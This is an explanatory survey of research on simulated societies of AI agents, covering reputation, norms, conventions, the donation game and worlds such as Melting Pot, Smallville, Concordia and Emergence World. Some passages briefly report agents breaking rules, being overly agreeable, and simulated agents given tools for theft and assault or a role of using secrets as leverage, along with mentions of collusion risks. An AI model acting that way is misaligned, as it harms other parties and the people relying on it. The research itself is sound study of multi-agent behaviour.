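# Simulating Societies of AI Agents: How Reputation, Norms and Shared Interpretations Emerge

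## Reputation, norms and conventions among AI agents

Researchers who simulate societies of AI agents put several programs into a shared world, let them meet repeatedly, and record how they come to treat each other. In this field, an agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and then observes what its action changed. The world is usually a persistent environment, meaning that its state and records carry over from one meeting to the next, so an agent's conduct on one day can put it at a disadvantage a week later. The researchers want to know whether the agents form opinions of each other, punish each other, and come to use words and rules in the same way.

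Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, trace the simulation of AI societies to agent-based modelling, in which simple hand-coded agents follow local rules while the researcher watches for patterns in the whole population. Robert Axelrod's models of the 1980s showed that norms can arise among self-interested agents. Luc Steels's naming game of 1995 showed that agents talking in pairs can build a common vocabulary with nobody in charge. Today's simulations differ mainly in using language models as the agents.

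### Ten agents and a store of credits

Suppose ten agents share a store of energy credits. Each needs credits to act and can draw on the store or, if it runs short, borrow from another agent. After a few simulated weeks, the other nine refuse to lend to Agent 7, which has borrowed several times and never repaid. Any agent that hoards credits loses access to the store for a day. Agents post the word "amber" to request a loan, and the others understand it. The group has also had to work out what counts as "hoarding", because the rule doesn't define it.

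Agent 7 has a reputation, which is what others believe about an agent based on its past conduct and use when deciding how to treat it. Such a belief may be just a number attached to Agent 7 or a line of text in another agent's memory, but it only counts as a reputation if others use it. If the other nine agents kept perfect records of Agent 7's defaults and went on lending to it anyway, those records would not amount to a reputation.

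The ban on hoarding is a norm, a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect of each other and back with approval or sanctions. A sanction is a penalty or reward that one agent gives another in response to its conduct, such as the day without access. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) finds roughly this understanding of norms across the social sciences. Two of her points about human norms also apply to simulations. First, a norm exists only while people believe it does. Second, people follow social norms on the condition that others do too, which is how she separates social norms from moral ones. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity.

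Norms are hard to detect because agents follow them conditionally. Ten agents might refrain from hoarding credits only because credits expire overnight, which makes hoarding pointless. To show that they are following a norm, a researcher has to show that their restraint depends on what the others do or will tolerate, for example by adding a few agents that hoard freely and watching whether the rest start hoarding too.

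In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) treat a norm as a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. They point out that human groups enforce harmful norms and "silly rules" that neither help nor hurt, as well as beneficial ones.

The word "amber" is a convention, one of several workable ways of coordinating, which agents follow because others follow it. "Violet" would have worked just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) distinguishes conventions, such as driving on the right in the United States, from mere regularities, such as the fact that everybody eats and sleeps. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as regularities that solve a coordination problem in a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls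 this arguably still the received view, though it argues that a single person can also have conventions, by coordinating with past and future selves.

Conventions can arise without an agreement. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising to. It is hard to imagine language beginning with an agreement, since, as Bertrand Russell remarked, elders who could not yet speak could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow. Conventions are therefore a good subject for simulation. Researchers can start with agents that have no common word for a request and see whether they develop one.

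The quickest way to tell a norm from a convention is to check whether an agent gains by deviating alone. An agent that breaks a convention by posting "violet" gets no loan, so it mainly hurts itself and nobody has to punish it. Under a norm of restraint, an agent that hoards while the others hold back gains unless somebody punishes it. Real cases are often mixed. Vinitsky and colleagues write that helpful norms can stabilize cooperation where individuals would gain by defecting and can select one of several possible equilibria, and that these two functions often intertwine.

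An interpretive convention is a shared way of deciding what an ambiguous word, message or rule means in a given case, such as what counts as "hoarding". Suppose Agent 3 holds 40 credits for a job that will use all of them. Agent 3 is hoarding if the word means holding more than 20 credits, but not if it means holding more than an agent can use. Either reading would serve the group if all the agents shared it. When half the agents use each, some neighbours penalise Agent 3 and others don't for the same conduct, so it ends up with two reputations and cannot tell from the penalties what to avoid. The agents also have a stake in which reading is adopted, since those with big jobs do better under the second, so the choice is less neutral than the one between "amber" and "violet".

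Vinitsky and colleagues describe a human case of the same problem. Drivers honk both to admonish each other and to warn of danger. Context usually makes clear which is meant, but a driver may take a warning as a punishment and drive differently afterwards. So a sanction's effect can depend on how the receiver interprets it, whatever the sender intended.

### Why an agent would help at all

Lending among the ten agents is a mixed-motive game, meaning their interests partly agree and partly conflict. All of them are better off when they lend to each other, but each is even better off if it borrows without lending.

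The simplest model of this is the donation game, in which one agent can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so helping costs the helper one credit and gives the other agent three. If two agents decide at the same time whether to help each other, the payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent helps | Other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
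| Agent helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the general form set out in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), each agent gets b − c when both help and 0 when neither does. When only one helps, the helper gets −c and the other gets b. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing always earns one credit more than helping: 3 instead of 2 if the other agent helps, and 0 instead of −1 if it refuses. Two agents that each consider only their own payoff therefore both refuse and get 0, though both would prefer the 2 they would get if both helped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that the simultaneous donation game is a special case of it whenever b > c > 0. They also explain that researchers on reputation prefer the donation game to the prisoner's dilemma because it has only two parameters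 and isolates the question of how an onlooker should revise its opinion of a donor after seeing a single act.

If the agents meet only once and nobody remembers what they did, a self-interested agent has no reason to help. Memory can change this in two ways.

Under direct reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it. Suppose Agent 1's partner helps until Agent 1 first refuses, then never helps again, and that after each meeting the two meet again with probability w. Helping every time earns Agent 1 an expected 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w). Refusing earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better when w is above 1/3, or in general above c/b, so a fairly modest chance of meeting again is enough, at least against a partner this strict.

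In a large population, the same two agents may almost never meet again, so direct reciprocity cannot work. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they treated third parties. For example, Agent 4 refuses to help Agent 7, which has never owed it anything, because Agent 7 failed to repay Agent 2. Agents learn about such behavior through reputation. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, such a system needs an action rule, which specifies how an agent should treat others given their reputations, and an assessment rule, which determines which actions earn a good or a bad reputation, including refusing to help a known defaulter.

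Sanctions can have a similar effect by changing the payoffs themselves. If the group reliably fines every refusal two credits, refusing an agent that helps brings 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from helping. In a group where nobody helps and nobody fines, refusing still brings more than helping (0 rather than −1). If we ignore the cost of imposing the fine, the dilemma has become a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and the agents' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. A norm can therefore sustain cooperation in a mixed-motive game, but it can collapse once enough members stop expecting others to keep it.

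### Two lines of research

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, from scratch through the rewards it receives. At first it acts roughly at random and has no concept of debt, fairness or blame. In Lin and colleagues' game, recipients issue signals about donors, each a number between 0 and 1 with no preset meaning. The agent has to learn from others' responses that a high number marks good standing.

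That is hard to learn because the reward for an act depends on what other agents do later. Agent 1 helps Agent 2, Agent 2 issues a signal about Agent 1, and Agent 5 later sees the signal and helps Agent 1. Lin and colleagues found that standard learning methods, which estimate the value of an action from sampled rewards, failed to connect the act to its later reward. In every setting where the right action depended on reputation, agents trained with these methods ended up treating every agent the same way. A method that calculates the effect of each action along the whole chain reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark.

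Still, this was one learner joining a population whose strategies the researchers had fixed. It is good evidence that an agent can work out an existing reputation system from observation, but weak evidence on whether a population could invent one. Lin and colleagues cite a discouraging 2021 result on that harder question. Anastassacos and colleagues gave trial-and-error learners public reputation labels and found that cooperation did not arise unless they seeded the population with fixed-strategy agents or added an internal bonus to the reward.

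A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a large language model with its situation and memories and carries out the action the model returns. The model has already trained on a vast body of human text, much of it about debts, gossip, punishment and game theory. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 explained that it chose to help because refusing would gain it 1 immediately but lose it later help worth 5 a round, and added that helping fitted a "subgame perfect equilibrium". This reasoning about reputation is sensible, but the agent did not learn that phrase from the other agents.

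Emergence is a group-level pattern that arises from interaction between agents and was not in their instructions. It is difficult to identify in language-model agents because, when they converge on a norm, they may have worked it out among themselves or each may have learned it in training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a "thin line between emergence and retrieval". Their example is Project Sid, a 2024 simulation that placed up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. The agents took on jobs such as farmer, miner and guard, and followed collective rules such as taxation. Nobody had scripted the interactions, but human writing often describes farmers and taxes, so the result is weaker evidence of emergence than it looks.

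Suppose the ten agents with the credit store are language-model agents, and they begin to punish hoarders on the third day. If each agent, alone on the first day, would already have said that hoarders deserve a penalty, the group added very little. The word "amber" could be better evidence of the group's influence. If researchers repeat the simulation many times from the same starting state and other runs settle on "violet" or another word, the choice would be hard to explain by training text alone, and each group's history would be the likelier cause. How much such checks can establish is disputed.

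Reinforcement-learning agents do not have this problem, though their designers can also build in tendencies. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a motivation to punish whatever their group punishes, without specifying what the norm forbids. For some purposes, the origin of a norm hardly matters. A ban on hoarding that came from the training data matters as much as one the agents arrived at together to someone who wants to know how deployed agents will treat each other.

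### Why researchers simulate

Agents from different developers now have to deal with each other. Self-driving cars are the clearest example. As Vinitsky and colleagues noted in 2021, vehicles from competing companies share the same roads, and each tries to get its own passengers to their destination quickly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare in early 2025, although some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars. They expected large populations of agents to follow as personal assistants and representatives.

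Developers meanwhile test their systems mostly in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues complain. Such tests miss the conflicts that can arise between agents that faithfully serve different users, and the errors that are tolerable in one agent but may compound across a network. They also miss things that do not exist for a single agent, such as reputation, which requires someone to hold it and someone else to act on it.

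*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict group dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures. This is more an assertion than a measurement, but it has some experimental support. In naming games with language-model agents that van Duijn and colleagues review, populations developed strong collective biases even where the individual agents had appeared unbiased.

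A simulation lets researchers choose which agents are in a group, change one rule, run it again and read the agents' messages to each other. Hammond and colleagues call for more open-ended simulations of this sort and for studies of how well they match real deployments. Those studies matter because, as Van Duijn and colleagues warn, a small variation in one agent can change the course of a whole simulation. A single run, however lifelike, is therefore weak evidence of how agents generally behave.

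## How the simulated worlds are built

The designers of a simulated world decide what the agents can see, remember and do to each other before the simulation starts. These choices prevent some social patterns from appearing and build others into the simulation.

### One time step

Nearly all of these worlds run in a loop. For the ten agents with the store of credits, one pass might go like this:

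1. The program updates the world. The store now holds 50 credits, and Agent 7 has walked over to Agent 4.
2. Each agent receives a partial observation. Agent 4 sees Agent 7 arrive. Agent 9 is elsewhere and sees nothing.
3. Each agent retrieves memories that bear on what it sees. Agent 4 finds a note that Agent 7 never repaid Agent 2.
4. Each agent chooses an action. Agent 7 asks for five credits, and Agent 4 refuses.
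5. The environment resolves the actions, which means working out what they change. Here no credits move. If two agents had reached for the last five credits in the store, the program would have had to decide who got them.
6. The program records the result, any agent that witnessed it adds it to memory, and the next pass starts from there.

Agent 9 will not know about the refusal unless another agent tells it. Gossip can matter in this world only because agents don't see every exchange.

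For reinforcement-learning agents, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the interaction loop as a partially observable Markov game. When the world is in state s, agent i sees only O(s, i), its own view of that state. Its policy picks an action based on everything it has seen and done so far. Once all N agents have chosen, the world moves to a new state with probabilities T(s, a₁, …, a_N), and each agent receives its own reward, R(s, a₁, …, a_N, i). The agents are not given O, T or R, so they have to learn the rules by playing.

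Language-model agents usually go through the same loop without the reward. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program that prompts it, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, has to store the state. An agent can therefore take into account that Agent 7 defaulted only if the harness includes that fact in the prompt.

### Trained agents among strangers

Agents that train together can become good at dealing with each other but bad at dealing with anyone else. Melting Pot, a set of test worlds that DeepMind released in 2021, checks for this. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical part of the world, such as the map, the objects and the way things move. The background population is a group of agents that the tested agents have never met. Researchers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as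 they like, but the agents can't learn any further once they are tested with the background population.

In the substrate called Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so each player would rather harvest and let someone else clean. Suppose two of the eight players are the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues call this visitor mode, and they often use it to test whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's norms and conventions. If six of the eight are under test, they call it resident mode, which shows whether the group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. In both modes, the score is the average reward of the tested agents alone.

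Two visitors could score well on this measure by only harvesting while six residents clean. A further test, universalization, addresses this by filling all eight places with copies of the same policy. If that policy never cleans, the river becomes polluted and all eight do badly. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' rewards, which would reveal visitors that gain at their expense.

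Another substrate, Commons Harvest, is a common-pool resource game, in which agents share a resource that collapses if they take too much. The resource is apples, and a patch never grows back once the players strip it bare. In the open version, every player must show restraint to save a patch. In the closed version, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, so a player can hold back without worrying that others will take the rest. Apples may therefore survive in the closed version because players can defend the rooms, even if no norm has emerged.

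The 2021 suite had more than 80 scenarios for two to 16 players, but none involved communication in language. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios on over 50 substrates and added roles, so that players in the same world can have different views and actions. The researchers like to think of training as a chance for a group to form its own civil society, with conventions, norms and institutions.

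The training set-up limits the kind of society that can form. Agapiou and colleagues rebuilt the substrate for each episode, or play-through, and changed the agents' player numbers each time, so player 3's behaviour in one episode is a poor guide to player 3's behaviour in the next. Agents could still form reputations within an episode if they could tell each other apart, but they carry into the next one only their trained policy, which is a set of habits for dealing with others in general.

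Those habits depend on what the designers reward. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximize their own. This may be because the group-trained agents had never practised with a selfish partner.

### What an agent remembers

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 in a small simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began as a paragraph about its job and acquaintances, which the program split into its first memories. At every time step, a server moved the agents, updated objects (a coffee machine went from "idle" to "brewing coffee") and sent each agent a description of what was within its visual range. The agent replied with a sentence about what it was doing, which the system turned into movement.

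Everything an agent perceived went into its memory stream, a time-stamped list of sentences. The list soon became too long for a prompt, so the program scored all the memories before each decision and passed on only the highest-ranked. The score is a weighted sum, and Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved it. The language model rates each new memory's importance from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a breakup). Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. To calculate it, the program turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how nearly they point in the same direction.

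Suppose Agent 7 asks Agent 4 for a loan. Two days ago Agent 7 broke a promise to repay, and an hour ago it said good morning. With importance written as a fraction of 10, and leaving out one rescaling step, the scores might be:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 7 broke its promise (48 hours ago) | 0.995⁴⁸ = 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.49 |
| Agent 7 said good morning (1 hour ago) | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.50 |

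The betrayal easily gets the highest score, and would at any age, because importance and relevance alone give it 1.7. Under this formula an agent can hold a grudge more or less indefinitely. Each retrieval also resets the memory's recency, so a betrayal recalled at every meeting still counts as recent.

The missing step rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If Agent 4 had only these two memories, the betrayal would score 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and the greeting 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Because recency decays slowly, rescaling increases its influence. In a two-day simulation, even the least recent memory has a raw recency of about 0.79, which rescaling turns into 0.

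The harness sometimes failed to retrieve relevant memories. When Park and colleagues interviewed the agents, Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard that his neighbour Sam was running. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party. Such failures limit the effect of reputation, because if the harness doesn't retrieve a borrower's default, it can't affect the next loan.

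The agents also formed reflections, which are general conclusions stored alongside the observations. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program showed the model the agent's latest 100 records and asked for three big questions that those records could answer. It then retrieved memories for each question and asked the model to draw insights from them and cite the supporting records. In one test, the researchers asked a student called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflections he chose Wolfgang, whom he met most often, though only in passing, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

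Reflection is probably the step that matters most for reputation. An agent can condense three records of unpaid loans into a single sentence, "Agent 7 does not repay its debts", which it may later retrieve like any other memory. It can also base further reflections on that sentence, so a hasty generalization may keep influencing its behaviour after the original evidence is no longer in the prompt.

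Plans kept the agents' behaviour coherent over a day. When the researchers prompted the model only for what an agent called Klaus should do at each moment, he ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and one. So each agent first drafted a plan for the day in five to eight parts, divided these into hours and then into stretches of five to 15 minutes, and revised the plan when something it saw called for a reaction.

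Park and colleagues tested the design by asking 100 people to rank interview answers by believability. The full design scored 29.9 on a rating scale derived from the rankings, against 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without any memory. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 23.0. Reflection made the answers more believable, but the comparison can't show whether a town without reflection would have developed differently, because all versions of an agent drew on memories from the same two-day simulation.

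In the best-known result, the researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold the party, and after two game days 13 of the 25 agents knew about it. Twelve had received invitations and five came. The researchers traced each claim to know about the party back to a conversation in the agent's memory, so the news did travel from agent to agent. The share of pairs that knew of each other also rose, from 16.7% to 74% of the 300 possible pairs, or from about 50 pairs to 222.

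Two of the errors matter more for the study of norms. First, agents broke rules that the designers had in mind but hadn't conveyed in the text or the program. Some walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, assuming it held several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, and some entered shops after closing time. Second, the agents were too agreeable, which Park and colleagues attribute to the model's training to follow instructions. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions that didn't suit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event. A town of such agents may look cooperative before any norm has formed.

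Smallville's language model is long out of date, but according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring rule introduced in *Generative Agents*. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) applies much the same loop to agents that host and attend social events. *UXAgent* (2025), which simulates people trying out websites, adjusts the weights so that modules that act quickly favour recent memories, while those that deliberate favour relevant ones. A similar change in Smallville could rank the greeting above the betrayal, so an agent's willingness to forgive may depend on a few weights in the harness.

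### A language model as referee

Smallville's designers built its places and objects by hand. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, leaves much of the environment to a language model. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) calls this model the game master, after the storyteller in Dungeons & Dragons. An agent writes what it is trying to do, for example "Alex makes breakfast". The game master decides whether the attempt succeeds, writes an event statement saying what happened, and tells each agent what it can observe. It also keeps the world consistent and resolves clashes between agents' actions.

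The researcher can name quantities, called grounded variables, that the game master has to track and check. In an economic simulation, these might include each agent's money. If an agent with three credits tries to pay five, the game master can reject the payment and tell the agent that the action was invalid.

Agents in Concordia can invent sanctions, which is useful for studying norms. Suppose Agent 4 writes, "I tell everyone at the store that Agent 7 can't be trusted, and I take back two of its credits." A world with a fixed menu of actions would need a predefined action for each part of this. In Concordia, the game master determines who hears the accusation, whether Agent 4 can get at the credits, and how many it ends up with.

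The drawback is that the game master can itself introduce the beginnings of a norm, because, like the agents, it has learned from human writing how groups treat defaulters. If its event statement says that the bystanders nod in agreement, it reports approval that none of the agents expressed. Grounded variables stop the game master from inventing money but not from inventing reactions like this, so a careful researcher has to read the event statements as well as the agents' messages.

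Concordia's agents are built from components that each supply one part of the prompt. One might summarize who the agent is, another its plan, and another what it has just seen and the time. These components draw on a long-term memory modelled on Smallville's. A researcher studying reputation could add a component that summarizes what the agent has heard about its current partner, then run the simulation with and without it. If lending to Agent 7 was the same in both runs, the summary was probably not affecting how the agents treated Agent 7.

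Components can also build in the behavior being studied. Vezhnevets and colleagues start from the idea that people decide how to act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in that situation. They stress that their agents do not choose by maximizing a reward or utility. An agent prompted to ask what a person like it would do is already looking for a norm to follow, so its conformity is less surprising than it would be in an agent that asks only what it stands to gain.

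### Rules in code and rules in text

The most elaborate and most recent of the four worlds is a town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergence World*. Their company, Emergence AI, built it to run for weeks. It has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and uses New York's time and weather. The main study ran parallel versions of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The versions differed only in which language models drove the agents.

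The agents act only through a set of more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, for moving, planning, sending messages and writing in a diary. Another 40 or so appear when the agent's recent reasoning makes them relevant. Up to 50 more are available only under certain conditions. For instance, an agent can do research only at the library, and some joint actions need the other agent's consent. Code enforces these conditions, so an action fails if they aren't met, whatever the agent writes.

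Each agent has three kinds of memory. The episodic memory is a time-stamped record of events, actions and conversations, which the system writes automatically. The diary holds the agent's own summaries of how things have gone. The relationship memory stores, for each other agent, a label such as "rival" or "best friend", a level of trust, and recent dealings. At the start of every turn, the system assembles a prompt with the agent's memories, relationships and needs, and a list of the other residents with their locations and approximate credit balances.

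Every prompt therefore includes trust levels and wealth. Smallville's agents had to retrieve or work out what they thought of a neighbour, whereas this system supplies a standing entry for each one. This makes lasting reputations much easier to form. It also means that the designers, not the agents, decided to keep a trust level for everybody.

The agents have reasons to come into conflict. Each starts with three credits and needs credits to restore its energy, which falls constantly. An agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Agents can earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. The theft tool takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. Its description includes a warning that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it, so a theft can damage the thief's reputation without anyone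 having to investigate.

The code prevents agents from voting anywhere except the town hall. Theft is forbidden only in the text, and agents still have a working tool for it. Only a rule like the one against theft can become a norm, because an agent has to be able to break a standard before others can hold it to that standard. Akkil and colleagues therefore included tools for theft, assault and arson, to see whether agents would use them and how the others would respond.

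The agents can make further rules by vote. Under the town's starting constitution, a proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so with ten agents a proposal needs six more votes. A separate language-model agent, which the residents can't see, then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, change the parameters of the simulation, register a tool that the residents have written, or create a new agent. It can also remove an existing agent, so a large enough majority can impose very severe sanctions.

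Much of the town's social life nevertheless comes from the prompt. The constitution makes voting a duty. One resident's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's is to gather secrets and use them as leverage. All residents have a need for influence, which they can satisfy by writing good blog posts or by punching someone, though the same passage calls violence criminal. The parallel worlds shared these instructions, which could well explain some of the conflict and politics they had in common but can't explain why their outcomes ranged from full survival to extinction.

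### What each design makes possible

| | Melting Pot | Smallville | Concordia | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Separate episodes; a billion training steps per agent in the 2022 version | Two game days | Set by the researcher | 15 days |
| Population | 2 to 16 players in the 2021 version | 25 | Set by the researcher | 10 |
| Memory | Past observations and actions, plus trained habits | Observations, reflections and plans, ranked by score | Long-term memory that components summarize | Event record, diary and relationship labels |
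| Actions | Game moves that depend on the substrate | Free text, which the system turns into movement and changes to objects | Free text, which the game master interprets | Over 120 tools, plus any that agents write |
| Enforcement | Physics of the substrate | Almost none beyond the map | Game master rejects invalid actions | Code blocks some actions; votes can penalize or remove agents |

An agent can only have a reputation if others can recognize it. If the ten agents with the credit store met under a new random name each day, Agent 2 would still know that somebody had failed to repay it, but nobody could refuse Agent 7 for that reason. At most, they could become warier of everyone. Others must also see an agent's conduct or hear about it. Smallville's agents can tell each other what they have seen, which the players in the 2021 version of Melting Pot could not do in words.

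Agents can enforce a norm only if they have some way to penalize misconduct. An ordinary action can be enough, such as refusing to lend to someone who has defaulted. But if the program splits the credits equally every morning, and agents can neither refuse nor take anything, they might send plenty of messages condemning hoarders without changing how much anyone hoards. How easily agents can punish also matters. In Emergence World, an agent needs six others to agree before it can change the rules, but it can retaliate alone and at once.

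A group also needs lasting records if its history is to outlast its members. Suppose only Agent 4 remembers that Agent 7 defaulted. If Agent 4 dies and a new agent takes its place, the newcomer can't learn about the default unless Agent 4 had posted it on a public board. Smallville keeps nearly all its social history in its agents' private memories. Emergence World has a billboard, blogs, a searchable archive and a constitution that agents can amend, so a rule can remain after all the agents who voted for it are gone.

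### Size and cost

Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars and several days of real time to simulate two days in Smallville, a town of 25 agents. The language model had to rate the importance of every observation, and generating each reflection, plan and line of dialogue took further calls. *UXAgent* saves time by rating importance only in its slower, deliberating modules. Melting Pot's agents don't need a language model, but Agapiou and colleagues trained each of them for a billion steps and repeated the training three times on every substrate.

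Designers trade off population, duration and model quality against each other. Akkil and colleagues report that Project Sid, the Minecraft simulation, ran for four hours of real time. They ran their own worlds for 15 days, but with only ten agents each, and they used smaller models to keep costs down.

Researchers cut back most on the number of runs. The five worlds in the Emergence World study produced a total of 70,489 logged actions, so running all five 20 times would produce about 1.4 million. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but their detailed figures come from one run per world.

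## Rules for judging others and their effect on cooperation

An agent that remembers every refused loan still has to decide whether to judge the other agent badly for each refusal. Suppose Agent 9 sees Agent 4 either help Agent 2 or refuse to. Agent 9 uses its assessment rule to mark Agent 4 as good or bad. When Agent 4 later needs help, its next partner uses that mark to decide whether to help.

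### How often agents must know a reputation

Indirect reciprocity works only if agents know their partners' reputations often enough. Let q be the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation. Suppose everyone in a large population helps unless they know the partner is bad. Compare one agent that always helps with one that never does, where each acts once as donor and once as recipient.

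- The helper pays c and always receives b, because nobody knows anything bad about it. It earns b − c.
- The refuser pays nothing, but receives b only from a partner that doesn't know its reputation. It earns (1 − q)b on average.

Helping is better when b − c > (1 − q)b. Subtracting b from both sides and changing signs gives c < qb, or

q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping earns more than refusing only if agents know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. If this probability, q, is 0.2, the helper earns 2 and the refuser 2.4. At q = 0.5, the helper still earns 2, but the refuser earns only 1.5. Direct reciprocity had the same threshold, c/b, for the chance of meeting again. In both cases, cooperation depends on how likely an agent is to be denied help later because it refused to help.

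The derivation assumes that the other agents already act on reputations and judge correctly. If nobody acts on them, a bad reputation has no consequences, and an agent does better by refusing to help at any q. So the condition describes when cooperation can last, but not how it could start. It also doesn't specify how refusing to help a known defaulter should affect an agent's reputation.

### Four assessment rules

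The four best-known rules set the same standard for how to treat good agents but different standards for how to treat bad ones. The code in the last column lists the four verdicts in order, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

| Rule | Donor helps a good agent | Donor refuses a good agent | Donor helps a bad agent | Donor refuses a bad agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | (1,0,1,0) |
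| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | (1,0,1,1) |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | (1,0,0,0) |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | (1,0,0,1) |

Suppose Agent 4, which has a good reputation, refuses to help Agent 7, which has a bad one.

Under image scoring, Agent 4 gets a bad reputation because only the act counts. If Agent 9 then refuses to help Agent 4 because of that reputation, Agent 9 gets a bad reputation too. The safest way to keep a good reputation is to help everyone, including defaulters. Lin and colleagues explain that unconditional helpers can therefore spread through the population, and that defectors can then exploit them.

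Under shunning, Agent 4 also gets a bad reputation, but it would have gotten one even if it had helped. Being paired with Agent 7 is enough, so bad reputations spread by contact.

Agent 4 stays good under both simple standing and stern judging. Helping Agent 7 would also have kept it good under simple standing, but would have made it bad under stern judging.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares the four rules in a mathematical model. In the model, 100 agents play the donation game with a benefit five times the cost. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those it considers good. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch strategies at random. The paper gives the code for stern judging as (1,0,0,0), which is the code for shunning. This is almost certainly a misprint, because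 under its written definition, agents should defect against bad individuals, and the two rules produce very different results in the model.

When all agents share the same opinion of each other, they help in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Cooperation is lowest under the two rules that give an agent a bad reputation for refusing to help a defector. Stern judging probably does better than simple standing because it also gives a bad reputation to agents that help defectors.

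### Errors and private opinions

These results depend heavily on the agents agreeing about who is good or bad. If a shared register wrongly lists Agent 4 as bad, the other agents refuse to help it for a while. But under stern judging they keep their good reputations when they refuse, and Agent 4 regains its own the next time it helps a good agent.

Now suppose there is no register, and only Agent 9 wrongly thinks Agent 4 is bad and so refuses to help it. The others think Agent 4 is good, so they mark Agent 9 as bad for refusing. Then Agent 3 helps Agent 4, and Agent 9 marks Agent 3 as bad for helping a bad agent. Agent 9's one mistake has damaged its own reputation and caused a second disagreement, about Agent 3.

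The reputation equations that Pires and colleagues use show how far this can go. Take a population in which everyone helps only those they consider good. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two hold the same opinion of the recipient. If a share r of all opinions are good and agents form them independently, two agents agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

Suppose that mistakes make 2% of opinions bad, so that r, the share of good opinions, is 0.98. If the agents repeatedly renew all their opinions at once and make no further mistakes, r falls to 0.96, 0.92, 0.86, 0.76, 0.64, 0.54 and finally 0.50. At that point, an agent is as likely to have a bad reputation as a good one, whatever it does. Even an agent that never helps is in good standing with half of its observers, because they think that the agent it refused deserved it. It receives as much help as anyone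 else and gives none, so others start to copy it.

Image scoring is less vulnerable because an observer doesn't need an opinion of the recipient. Two agents that see Agent 4 refuse will both mark it as bad, whatever they think of Agent 7. In the model, only rules close to image scoring sustained even moderate cooperation when opinions were private, while stern judging, which had previously given the best result, sustained almost no cooperation.

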